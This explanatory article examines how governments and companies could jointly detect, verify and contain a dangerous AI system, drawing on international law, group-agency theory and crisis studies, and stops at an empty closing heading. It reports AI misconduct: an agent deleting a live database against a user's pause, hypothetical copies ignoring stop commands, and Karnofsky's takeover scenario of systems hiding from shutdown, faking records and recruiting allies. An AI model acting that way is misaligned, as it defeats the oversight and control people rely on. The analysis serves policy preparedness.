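# International coordination capacity for responding to catastrophic AI risk

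## What a joint response to a dangerous AI system would involve

International coordination capacity for responding to catastrophic AI risk is the ability of states, companies and international bodies to detect a shared danger from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, agree on what it is, and carry out compatible actions in time. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI systems cause harm on the scale of many countries or of humanity, by acting outside human control or through misuse. Actions are compatible if they do not undo each other, even if they differ. For example, one government might cut power to a building while another passes on evidence.

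The word "catastrophic" covers both permanent and recoverable outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three permanent ones: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a lasting loss of people's influence over their own future. A disaster can severely damage a dozen countries without causing any of these. A joint response needs functioning governments, so it matters mostly in recoverable disasters or before a permanent outcome sets in.

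As of December 2026, the leading AI systems work as agents, which write and run software, operate other programs, and work through long tasks with little supervision. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by Chinese and international experts, charts the length of tasks that agents complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. These tasks are now many hours long, though METR, the research organisation that produces the figures, warns that anything beyond sixteen hours is highly uncertain. Some systems are also skilled at hacking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says researchers should continuously monitor models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in case they could power fully autonomous cyber agents.

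Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. An incident in July 2025 met only the first condition. An agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked for a pause in changes, but the damage stayed inside one firm and the platform quickly added safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for policymakers, reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and the Singapore Consensus for cases with no clear path to regaining control. These narrower definitions suit research on worst cases, but they are awkward for an official who must quickly decide whether to contact other governments, since nobody knows whether a case meets them until somebody has tried to regain control.

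Researchers disagree widely on how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some experts who find it implausible and others who think it likely enough to deserve attention given how bad it could be. Ordinary government planning handles such disagreement poorly. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, or with an assessed likelihood below one in 100,000 years. The paper proposes that governments instead work out what they must be able to do across many scenarios, which they can do without first agreeing on how likely each scenario is.

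Most work on AI safety concerns prevention, while this section concerns response. Developers and regulators try to prevent serious harm before it is imminent by training systems to behave as intended, testing them for dangerous abilities, restricting their release, or slowing development. Response begins once a system is already doing serious harm or is about to. The two overlap because the same regulator and legal powers may serve both, and because a government has to build its powers of response in advance. But a country with no AI industry can leave most prevention to others and may still need to respond if a data centre on its soil is running a system developed elsewhere.

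### The six response steps

In a hypothetical case, a company in country A has built a powerful AI system, and copies of it run in data centres in countries A, B, C and D. The company owns the data centres in A and B. In C it rents capacity from a cloud provider, and in D a local firm runs a licensed copy on its own machines. Staff in A notice that copies are attacking computer networks nobody told them to attack, and that the usual commands for stopping them do not work reliably.

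A joint response has six steps: detect, verify, notify, decide, contain, and sustain. At any given step, the people who have the information often lack the power to act on it.

Detection falls almost entirely to the company. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten documented incidents. It finds that for most types of incident, only developers can see the hazard early, and they have the least institutional incentive to report it. So at this point the governments of B, C and D know nothing. They might learn something from victims or from their own intelligence services, and outside detection sometimes works. Intelligence analysis, journalism and media audits exposed one group of Russian influence campaigns in the sample that pooled data from every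 developer would have missed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of detecting loss of control from open sources, recommends that providers and policymakers explore sharing data on incident signals and, as a longer-term goal, build a federated international monitoring capability.

Governments look better prepared to detect a dangerous AI system than to carry out most of the later steps of a response. The World Internet Conference rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026, and found relatively stable arrangements for monitoring risk signals in about two-thirds of the countries. Public documents record what a state has set up, so they may overstate how well it could use those arrangements under pressure.

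Next, somebody has to verify that the attacks really come from the system, that no person is secretly directing it, and that the copies in C and D are affected too. The evidence is in the records of the company, the cloud provider and the firm in D, and each government can compel only the organisations within its reach to hand them over. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which a simulated US National Security Council faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who or what was behind the attack emerged as a key need for shaping the international response.

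Officials in D may also doubt A's account, suspecting that A is shielding its company or exaggerating the danger to shut down a rival's business. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), which examines incidents with autonomous agents in 2026, attributes part of the trouble to poor coordination among the responsible organisations. It proposes a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of evidence, and agreed terms for giving independent parties access to that record. In the four-country case, agreed access would probably matter most, since D's experts could then read the logs themselves.

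A warning must pass from the company to its own government and from that government to the others, and both links are weak. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, two of the main laws on reporting AI incidents, mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues note that if a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, leave the developer's hands, SB 53 counts this as a critical safety incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. They found only one trigger in either law that does not require confirmed harm, the SB 53 provision on systems that deceive their developer to subvert controls. The company in A might therefore see the attacks begin and have no duty to report them. The criteria proposed by Gomez and colleagues would treat loss of developer control as grounds for immediate international escalation, much as the World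 Health Organization's rules oblige a state to report a single case of smallpox.

The second link depends on A's government, because only it can trigger the response in B, C and D. About a quarter of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference study have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Fewer than 30% have them for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

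Then each of the four governments has to decide what to do in its own territory. A's officials know the most but can give orders only in A, and the only government with lawful authority over the data centre in D is D's, whose officials know the least. Even within one government, it may be unclear who should act. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a model that has escaped onto rented cloud computers and ask which agency would be in charge, whom it should consult, and what legal powers it would need to get access to cloud companies or order a shutdown. They add that governments can agree in principle to act at a certain threshold and then stall over where it lies or whether anyone has crossed it, as has happened in climate negotiations. Borrowing the AI companies' own thresholds would not help much, because they differ between developers and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a system has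 crossed one.

Containment requires physical action by the people who run buildings, cables and power supplies. Governments can order them to act if the law allows it and the orders reach the right person. About 40% of the 24 countries have stable arrangements for emergency response to AI incidents, and about a fifth have them for controlling how AI systems are deployed. Containment is a weakest-link problem, meaning that it succeeds only if every participant does its part. If three of a system's four copies are shut down, this may achieve little if the fourth continues to attack.

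A response within a single state can also fail because one capability is missing. In a pilot study, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government capabilities against scenarios from four classes of threat. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitutes available, so lacking any one of those 12 would make the response fail. Scenarios about biological weapons required few. The researchers rightly treat these results as tentative, because they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities they had listed and had at most two ratings of each.

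The last step is to sustain the response by keeping the copies switched off until the danger has gone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) observes that lifting containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started. Yet the shutdown does more harm each day, and it harms some countries more than others. If hospitals in D depend on the data centre there, D's government has a strong reason to reopen first, and the other three have no authority to stop it. They also cannot easily tell whether D's machines are safe to restart, because each government sees only its own site.

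### Matching the response to the incident

Gruetzemacher's paper is the most developed attempt so far to match measures to kinds of incident. It uses the narrow definition of loss of control, which covers cases where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Governments need a response plan for the first case. No response plan can help in the second, so the only useful measures are those taken beforehand to make such a situation less likely, such as keeping a physical shutdown switch for power stations under human control.

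The framework divides those costly cases into adversarial and accidental incidents. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally works to undermine human control. In an accidental one, people lose control for structural reasons, either because many systems interact faster than people can supervise or because a society depends on AI so heavily that it can no longer collectively decide to switch it off.

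Gruetzemacher argues that accidents require circuit-breakers, automatic devices that people install beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall rapidly, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Responding to an adversary requires escalation instead, a series of deliberate steps that need approval from progressively higher officials. Each step stays in force until someone has verified that the threat is gone. Circuit-breakers are politically easier, and governments could begin installing them now, whereas preparing to escalate requires the kind of authority that states reserve for national security.

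Severity then determines the class of response. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures place substantial restrictions on critical infrastructure, and Class 2 measures include widespread emergency shutdowns of that infrastructure.

| Class | Adversarial incident: escalation | Accidental incident: circuit-breakers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic off switches, closed test environments, compulsory human checkpoints |
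| 1 | Dividing or shutting networks, denial of computing power, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on computing |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders |

The other variable is what Gruetzemacher calls systemic entrenchment, meaning how deeply AI has become part of critical infrastructure. A capable system that has only just slipped out of control, and still depends on computers the authorities can identify, can be contained fairly easily for a short time. The worst case is the same system built into power, finance and transport. In the four-country example, entrenchment is low if the four copies do office work. If D's electricity grid and half its ministries run on the local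 copy, there are still only four buildings to switch off, but switching off the one in D would itself cause a national emergency.

With four data centres involved, the incident is already past Class 0, and states would need to cooperate. The framework's table lists international action but doesn't specify who would arrange it. The paper's limitations section lists the missing discussion of international coordination among its most significant gaps, and acknowledges that no single nation could manage a major, entrenched incident without either cooperating with other nations or violating their sovereignty. Detection and verification are also outside the paper's scope. The table's entry for several countries jointly triggering a circuit-breaker is in Class 2, where Gruetzemacher considers circuit-breakers generally unsuitable because a false alarm would do so much damage.

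The choice between escalation and circuit-breakers depends on whether an incident is adversarial or accidental, and the four governments would have to decide that early, on poor and unequal evidence. If A judges the incident adversarial, it will keep its data centres shut for weeks. If C judges it an accident, it will reset after a day. Both would be following the framework correctly, but the joint response would fail. Governments could also disagree about which class to choose. Under the framework's rule, the damage from an incident should be roughly as great as the damage the measures would do. Because D depends on the system, it would reach that point much later than B. These problems don't count against the framework as a guide for one government, but four governments would need to agree on the classification as well as on the facts.

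### Options that one country could try alone

A powerful state might prefer to act alone if international agreement is so hard to reach. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three options with global reach that the United States might conceivably carry out alone at short notice. It assumes an extreme case in which an AI system is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

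The most drastic option, which Vermeer doubts is viable, is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and power grids below. Each detonation produces a strong pulse over only around 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 of them. Ordinary buildings give some shielding, and nobody can know how much damage the pulse would do to modern equipment without trying it. Power cuts could cripple the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself. No other state would formally have to agree to the plan, but in practice it would depend on the eight other nuclear-armed states not retaliating. They would see something that looked exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and might respond in kind unless they had received a credible explanation.

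Shutting down the internet is the second option, and the number of states it requires depends on the method. The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses rests on 13 root servers, which 12 organisations operate. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so four governments could in principle shut the directory down. But stored copies of the directory would keep most of the internet working for about a day, and a capable AI system might not need the directory.

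Stopping traffic between the large backbone networks would have a greater effect, but a government acting alone would need control of nearly all the companies that run them, and most of these are probably outside the United States. No list of these companies has been published, so nobody can say exactly how many states would have to take part. Physically disconnecting the world's cables and exchange points would take near-unanimous international agreement and thousands of people at hundreds of sites. Even disabling the few busiest exchanges, which carry a disproportionate share of traffic, would involve Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. Any lasting shutdown would do enormous damage, since finance, public safety and industrial control systems all use the internet. It would contain the AI system without removing it, and governments would then have to organise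 the removal without the internet.

The third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to work and less destructive than the alternatives, but the programs are speculative and people might lose control of them too. Vermeer does not specify how many states would need to consent. One country, such as the United States, could launch the programs alone, but they would run on computers in other countries, whose governments would probably not see that as its decision alone.

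Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has already spread worldwide, so prevention is a top priority. Vermeer also concludes that planning with partners before a crisis would give states better options than any of them has alone. These are the local options that the study set aside. In the four-country case, the least disruptive effective measure is probably to cut power to four known buildings, which would require an order from each of the four governments.

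The pilot ratings by Mengesha and colleagues point the same way, though the sample was very small. International joint action ranked at or near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright, which ranked containing the deployed system first. These results suggest that a government needs partners in most scenarios, but also needs someone who can switch off the machines running the system.

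## In what sense humanity could act as one actor

People often predict that humanity will, or won't, respond to catastrophic AI risk in time. In the four-country case, "humanity responds" could describe three different events. The four governments could form a unified actor, a group that reaches judgements and carries out decisions as a single agent would. They could act separately, each for its own reasons, and still end up with all four data centres switched off. Or country A could disable every copy itself, by sabotage or force, and claim to have acted for everyone.

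A unified actor needs some procedure for turning many opinions into one. Coordination capacity requires only that separate actors' actions fit together, which can happen even by luck. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) observes that nuclear deterrence has so far helped prevent catastrophe without amounting to coordinated action towards a shared interest. That seems right, and although nuclear war still didn't happen, nobody can count on such an outcome next time.

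A single power acting for all of humanity would need enormous reach, and Vermeer's findings indicate that even the United States probably lacks it once a system has spread worldwide. A second problem is who authorized that power to act for everyone. Sandberg (2025), in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "singleton", a hypothetical world order that can act as one agent. Sandberg points out that the concept does not specify how such an order would deliberate, so it might reduce risk effectively and still behave terribly.

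### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for agency in their book *Group Agency* (2011), which *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises. On their account, an agent is anything that has beliefs or other states that represent the world, desires or preferences that motivate it, and a capacity to process the two and act on them. List and Pettit think that companies, governments, churches and universities can meet these conditions. For example, a company can believe that its AI model is safe, in the sense that its board has accepted a safety report, and sell the model because of that belief, even while several directors privately doubt the report.

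Humanity fits these conditions badly. Billions of people have beliefs about AI, but no procedure settles which of those beliefs count as humanity's. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency, including authorising a voice for the group and a capacity for commitment. Pettit holds that states operate as group agents, but nobody can speak for humanity in a way that binds its members. If D's government asks whether the rest of the world will keep its copies switched off, nobody can promise that it will.

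The philosopher Toby Ord nevertheless treats humanity as a group agent, made up of everyone across all time, in a passage that Sandberg quotes from *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks that could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord considers this agent's character, including its virtues and vices, but leaves open whether these traits matter morally in themselves or are simply a useful way to diagnose weaknesses.

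Ord (2020), in *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, concedes that humanity "is not a coherent agent", because people disagree deeply and constantly compete, but replies that the same is true of all collective agents, and that people still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. This supports talking about humanity in the same way, but it is weaker evidence of what humanity can do, because a company has a board that can settle disagreements and humanity has no equivalent.

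The agent in *The Precipice* seems to be partly something that Ord hopes people will build. In a passage reproduced in *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he describes humanity as lacking the "maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid irrecoverable mistakes. He also told the interviewer Andy Fitch that humanity can gain the wisdom, prudence and patience it needs only through new institutions.

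The same caution applies to Ord's remark in a 2019 talk that humanity's future is almost entirely within humanity's control. Ord estimates the chance of a natural existential catastrophe at no more than about one in 10,000 per century, and the risk from emerging dangers, chiefly engineered pandemics and AI, at roughly one in six over the coming century. By those estimates, humanity's future depends far more on what people do than on natural hazards. But an outcome, such as a traffic jam, can depend entirely on people's actions without anyone being able to choose it.

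Sandberg applies a stricter test by asking whether humanity controls its actions through reflection and choice. Sandberg doubts it does, because its institutions have too little control over what everyone does in a semi-anarchic system of states, but sees the beginnings of such control in agreements like the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Small groups can also build institutions that steer the whole world, as the delegates at Bretton Woods did in 1944 when they set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

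A group can get something done without being an agent, as when bystanders who have never met lift a car off a cyclist. Philosophers disagree about what follows for much larger groups. Schwenkenbecher, in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, argues that people in an unstructured group can hold duties jointly. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, accepts that groups can have abilities without being agents, but denies that groups as large as humanity can have obligations. Wringe (2025), in *Collective Regret and Collective Obligation without Collective Agents*, considers harms that no existing agent could have prevented, but that people could have prevented by forming a new agent.

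Wringe's cases most closely resemble four governments with no plan. It may be that the governments could contain the system together, but that no official has both the power to do so and the job of organising the effort.

### Three powers vote on a shutdown

Forming a single agent takes more than bringing everyone together, even if everyone is sensible and honest. Suppose three powers, A, B and C, control all the data centres that run a suspect system. They agree that they should shut it down if, and only if, it is dangerous and a shutdown would work. They then decide each proposition by majority vote.

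| Power | The system is dangerous | Shutdown would work | Shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each power's views are consistent. B thinks the danger is real but a shutdown is useless, perhaps because copies have already escaped. C thinks a shutdown would work but sees no reason for one. Yet as a group they have declared that the system is dangerous, that shutting it down would work, and that they won't shut it down. These three declarations are inconsistent under the rule they all accepted.

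In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) presents the discursive dilemma as the general form of a paradox from law, in which a panel of judges can reach one verdict by voting on each issue and the opposite verdict by voting on the outcome. He argues that any group that professes purposes will face this dilemma. Such a group has to impose consistency on its collective judgements, because members who are each consistent can still produce inconsistent judgements as a group.

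This pattern would appear in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9% of the time, even if each power judged each premise by tossing a coin. A real crisis might produce it more often, because governments' doubts aren't random. A rival of the developer's home country has a motive to doubt the danger, and a country that depends on the system has a motive to doubt the remedy.

The powers could decide by their votes on the two premises. They would then order a shutdown that two of the three oppose, and those two own some of the data centres. This rule also gives B and C a reason to lie. B could block the shutdown by voting that the system is harmless, and C by voting that a shutdown wouldn't work. Either lie would distort a technical finding that the others rely on.

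Alternatively, they could vote only on the shutdown. This respects what each power wants, but the system keeps running and the group can't explain why, since majorities have rejected both possible reasons for leaving it on. If they required unanimity instead, neither premise would pass, so the group would have no view and the system would still run by default.

Better evidence would help more than a better voting rule. If an inspection convinced C that the system is dangerous, C would change its vote on the shutdown too, and majorities would support all three propositions. The same would happen if engineers convinced B that a shutdown would work. Even then, one power would dissent, and its data centres might still be running.

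### Governments and companies are divided too

The example gives each power a single opinion, which real governments seldom have. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Allison (1968) describes the maker of government policy as "a conglomerate of large organizations and political actors". He develops three models for explaining what governments do and applies them to the American naval blockade of Cuba in 1962, after the Soviet Union began installing nuclear missiles there.

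The rational-policy model treats the nation as one person with one set of goals. An analyst works out what problem the nation faced and why its action was a reasonable solution. On this account, President Kennedy's advisers weighed six options during the Cuban missile crisis, from doing nothing to invading. They favoured a blockade because it was firm without being an attack, and because it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Allison regards the crisis as an ideal case for this model, since a small group made the decision under an ultimate threat to the nation.

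The organisational-process model treats government actions as the output of large organisations following their routines. Leaders can choose among existing routines but can rarely invent a new one on the spot. Allison illustrates this with Pearl Harbor. By 7 December 1941, the commander of the US Pacific Fleet had received a war warning, a report that Japan had changed its codes, and notice that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. A single rational actor would have moved the fleet out of harbour and sent up air patrols, but the navy did the same on 7 December as it had done the day before.

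In the bureaucratic-politics model, what a government does results from bargaining among officials and may be something none of them wanted. Allison illustrates the three models with a chess game shown on a screen that displays only the moves. A spectator would at first assume that one person was playing each side. After several games, the spectator might suspect a loose alliance of organisations, each moving its own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players bargaining over every move.

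These models have critics. The historian Barton Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of Allison's *Essence of Decision* in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He contends that the new edition neither explains the crisis nor resolves some of the first edition's conceptual problems. The models are still a useful source of questions about a government facing an AI emergency.

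For country D, the rational-policy question is whether a shutdown serves the national interest. The organisational question is whether any agency in D has ever rehearsed switching off a data centre. If none has, a minister's order may have no effect for days. The bureaucratic question is which agencies would lose from a shutdown. An energy ministry that runs the grid on the local copy might demand an exemption that the interior ministry opposes. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people tend to see rivals as more unified than they are. Officials in A could therefore easily mistake confusion in D for a refusal.

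A state can be internally divided and still be a group agent in List and Pettit's sense. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, Kennedy ordered a blockade and the navy carried it out. Humanity is more divided than any government, and nobody has the authority to give it such an order.

Allison's questions also apply to AI companies. The four-country case involves three firms as well as four governments. The developer's security staff might want to stop every copy at once, while its lawyers worry about contracts and its sales staff argue on behalf of the customer in D. A government's shutdown order has to pass through each firm's own routines.

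*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes another problem inside such organisations. A group never fully specifies what it wants from its members, and human staff fill the gaps with common sense and unwritten norms, such as not embarrassing the company. AI systems that replace those staff may lack this knowledge and work towards goals that conflict with the group's. Ministries and companies that hand over more work to AI could therefore become less able to act as agents. In a loss-of-control incident, some of the AI systems helping to respond might be copies of the suspected model.

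### The argument that humanity would win

Optimists often overlook these divisions. They argue that people would act together to stop a dangerous AI system because they share an interest in survival, and that they would succeed because humanity's combined resources exceed those of any AI system.

Nearly everyone wants to survive, which makes an AI takeover different from a civil war, in which large groups stand to gain from one side's victory. But people who want to survive may still oppose a particular shutdown. If the disaster looks recoverable, D may reasonably fear the power cut more than the AI. Some people might also help the AI. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) suggests that AI systems could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of good treatment later.

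It is also unclear whether the people building AI share an interest in slowing down. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) classes AI governance as a coordination failure, in which developers and states would all prefer universal restraint but each has a reason to accelerate. It acknowledges that this shared preference depends on assumptions about the risk. Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, says in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that the race to build human-level AI isn't a coordination failure. If some developers would keep racing even after everyone else had stopped, an agreement to slow down would not give them an outcome they already want.

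The claim that shared interest produces joint action is the most doubtful of the three. The economist Mancur Olson explained why a common interest doesn't by itself make people act on it, and the discursive dilemma shows that even willing parties can fail to reach a coherent decision. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that any deal on AI would be hard to enforce because software is hard to verify and no global authority exists. The optimist's case requires only that the parties act in compatible ways, not that they form a single actor, but they still have to act in time, and a shared interest doesn't guarantee that.

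Karnofsky's essay mainly disputes the premise about resources. It sets aside why AI systems might turn on people and examines what would happen if they did so in coordination. They would not need to be superintelligent. Suppose a developer trains one system that can do anything a person can do remotely on a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so the machines used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, buy or rent more hardware, and research ways to run more copies on each machine.

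The figure depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs to run. If each needed ten times as much, the same machines would support a tenth as many copies, which would still be tens of millions.

People could try to unplug the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would hinder the AI systems, and that people could drastically reduce the number of systems by attacking the few areas where most servers are. The systems would therefore need somewhere safe from shutdown. Human allies might buy property and rent servers for them, or the systems might fake records so that a company thought its machines were doing ordinary work. Until they were ready, the systems would mostly behave well, just as rebels tend to avoid isolated attacks that are sure to fail.

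Karnofsky's argument shows that the relevant comparison is between what the AI systems control and what people can use against them in time and in compatible ways, not between total resources. Most of humanity's resources would play no part in the contest. Some might even help the AI systems, which could by then be operating robots and military equipment.

But Karnofsky's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the AI systems coordinate with each other. Under a useful standard from Sienicki and Sienicki, a claim that one action could set off a cascade of failures should specify the action, how the failure spreads, and which barriers would have to fail. By a similar standard, Karnofsky gives a plausible outline of how the AI systems would gain power, but less reason to think that company audits, banks and intelligence services would all miss it. Outnumbering the AI systems would also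 not help against the large-scale failures that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, in which there is no coordinated enemy. Systems that share models or data make the same errors, and linked infrastructure spreads the damage.

Another reply to Karnofsky is that humanity's combined resources may not be needed. A small coalition that controlled most of the advanced chips on which AI systems run might be enough, whatever the rest of the world did. A few countries and companies control most of these chips. American firms design most of them, one Taiwanese firm manufactures most of them, and the United States and China house a large share. Such a coalition would be a few powers acting for everyone, which would raise doubts about who authorised them.

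Whether a shutdown would work depends on how much computing power the rogue system needs. Suppose 300 million copies were running evenly across the world's advanced chips. If the coalition switched off 90% of those chips, 30 million copies would remain. If it also cut off the supply of new chips, the copies would struggle to multiply, so the coalition could probably prevent the system from winning by numbers. It could not reliably stop a system that does its damage with a few hundred copies on rented machines. Karnofsky thinks that even if people used only a tiny part of the world's computing power for human-level AI, a single system could hack into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few allies and grow.

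The coalition would have to act before the system had a safe site, and it would lose access to most of its own AI by doing so. It would probably have to include rivals, because an American-led group without China would have no lawful way to switch off chips in Chinese data centres. Three members are enough to produce the discursive dilemma, and each would be a conglomerate of the kind Allison describes. Even so, a few governments and a dozen or so companies could agree beforehand on what evidence would justify a shutdown and who would carry it out. That is a much smaller task than uniting humanity, and it would cover cases where a dangerous system depends on large numbers of advanced chips.

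## What follows from the absence of world government

If a few governments and companies agree beforehand on when to shut down a dangerous AI system and one of them later refuses, the others cannot appeal to anyone who could make it comply. International relations scholars call this condition anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can compel them. Anarchy in this sense is compatible with order, since letters and airliners cross borders every day under rules that no world government enforces.

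The political scientist Kenneth Waltz built *Theory of International Politics* (1979) around the absence of world government. Within a state, some people have the right to give orders and others have a duty to obey, but no such rights or duties exist between states. A person under attack can call the police, while a government under attack has to rely on itself and whatever allies it can find. Waltz did not think this made relations between states bloodier than life inside them, and pointed out that some of the deadliest wars of the nineteenth century were civil wars.

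Waltz concluded that states in this position care about how a bargain divides the gains, as well as whether they gain at all. Two rivals might both be safer if they switched off a suspect system for three months, yet either might refuse for fear that the other would use the time to catch up. Alexander Wendt, another political scientist, replied in *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992) that anarchy itself does not force states to be so suspicious. Britain and France, for example, both have nuclear weapons, and neither fears the other's. Wendt's correction is fair, but it gives limited reassurance here because the United States and China, which house a large share of the world's advanced chips, treat each other as rivals.

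Without a world government, law between states rests mostly on consent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not agreed to it. A state that has joined a treaty can often leave. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it, can bind states that never signed a treaty. But it usually forms slowly, and a state that objects from the start is generally not bound by it. A treaty on dangerous AI would therefore bind only the countries willing to join, and the countries with the dangerous data centres may not be among them.

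### Who could order a data centre to switch off?

Suppose that, in the four-country case, A, B and C want the data centre in D switched off and D's government refuses. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Officials from A who walked into the data centre and cut the power would be exercising A's power on D's territory.

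| Who might act | What they could lawfully do about the site in D | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| D's government | Order the shutdown and enforce it | Its own laws and its own willingness |
| A's government | Make the developer end the licence and stop updates; ban chip exports to D | No power to enforce anything inside D |
| International Court of Justice | Issue a binding order to D | D must have accepted the court's jurisdiction |
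| UN General Assembly | Recommend a shutdown | Its recommendations do not bind D |
| UN Security Council | Order a shutdown, impose sanctions, authorise force | The veto, and a lack of forces of its own |

D might be breaking the law by refusing. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Once A has given D good evidence of the attacks, D probably has a duty to do something about them. But this duty does not give A the right to carry it out for D.

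Only the Security Council could lawfully overrule D. Five of its 15 members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, the Council must first determine that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It can then call for provisional measures under Article 40, impose measures short of armed force under Article 41, and authorise military action under Article 42. Article 25 obliges all UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter's usual protection for a state's domestic affairs does not apply to enforcement under Chapter VII.

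These powers are broad enough to cover a data centre. The Council could require D to shut the site down and admit inspectors. If D refused, the Council could forbid all other countries to sell it chips and order them to cut its communications, which Article 41 explicitly lists as a measure. As a last resort, it could authorise willing states to destroy the building. The Council gave a similar order in December 2006, when it required Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment and banned the supply of related equipment, but Iran continued enriching.

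Article 39 would probably not be a serious legal obstacle. The Council has treated terrorism and the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa as threats to peace, so it does not need to identify a hostile state. It might still struggle to reach a finding about AI. *Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that the Council was designed for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, and has barely worked out how AI bears on Article 39. The Council also has no structured access to technical expertise on AI risks. Its ambassadors would have to judge whether the copies in D were really attacking anyone, and a member that wanted to protect D could always call the evidence inadequate.

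The veto is a much bigger obstacle. A decision needs nine votes, and a permanent member can defeat it by voting against it, even if the other 14 members are in favour. An abstention does not block a decision. The Charter requires the parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI, but it has no such rule for votes under Chapter VII. China or the United States could therefore veto an order against a data centre on its soil. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine, although 11 members voted for the resolution. In practice, the Council could order a shutdown only in a country that is neither a permanent member nor protected by one.

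Somebody would also have to enforce the order. The UN's founders expected members to make troops available to the Security Council, but no state ever signed the necessary agreement, so the Council relies on states that volunteer forces. It can decide quickly when its permanent members agree. The Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it began, 2 August 1990, and imposed sanctions four days later, but Iraqi troops stayed until an American-led coalition drove them out the following February.

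If the Council were blocked, A might claim a right to act anyway. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments accept that a cyberattack could count as one if it did as much damage as bombs. But D's government did not launch this attack. The United States holds that a state may use force on the territory of a government that is unwilling or unable to stop an attack coming from it, but many other states reject this doctrine. A could instead plead necessity, which excuses breaking an obligation only when that is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The plea fails if the act seriously harms an essential interest of the other state, so it would probably fail if D's hospitals run on the local copy.

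### The Security Council session of 23 September 2026

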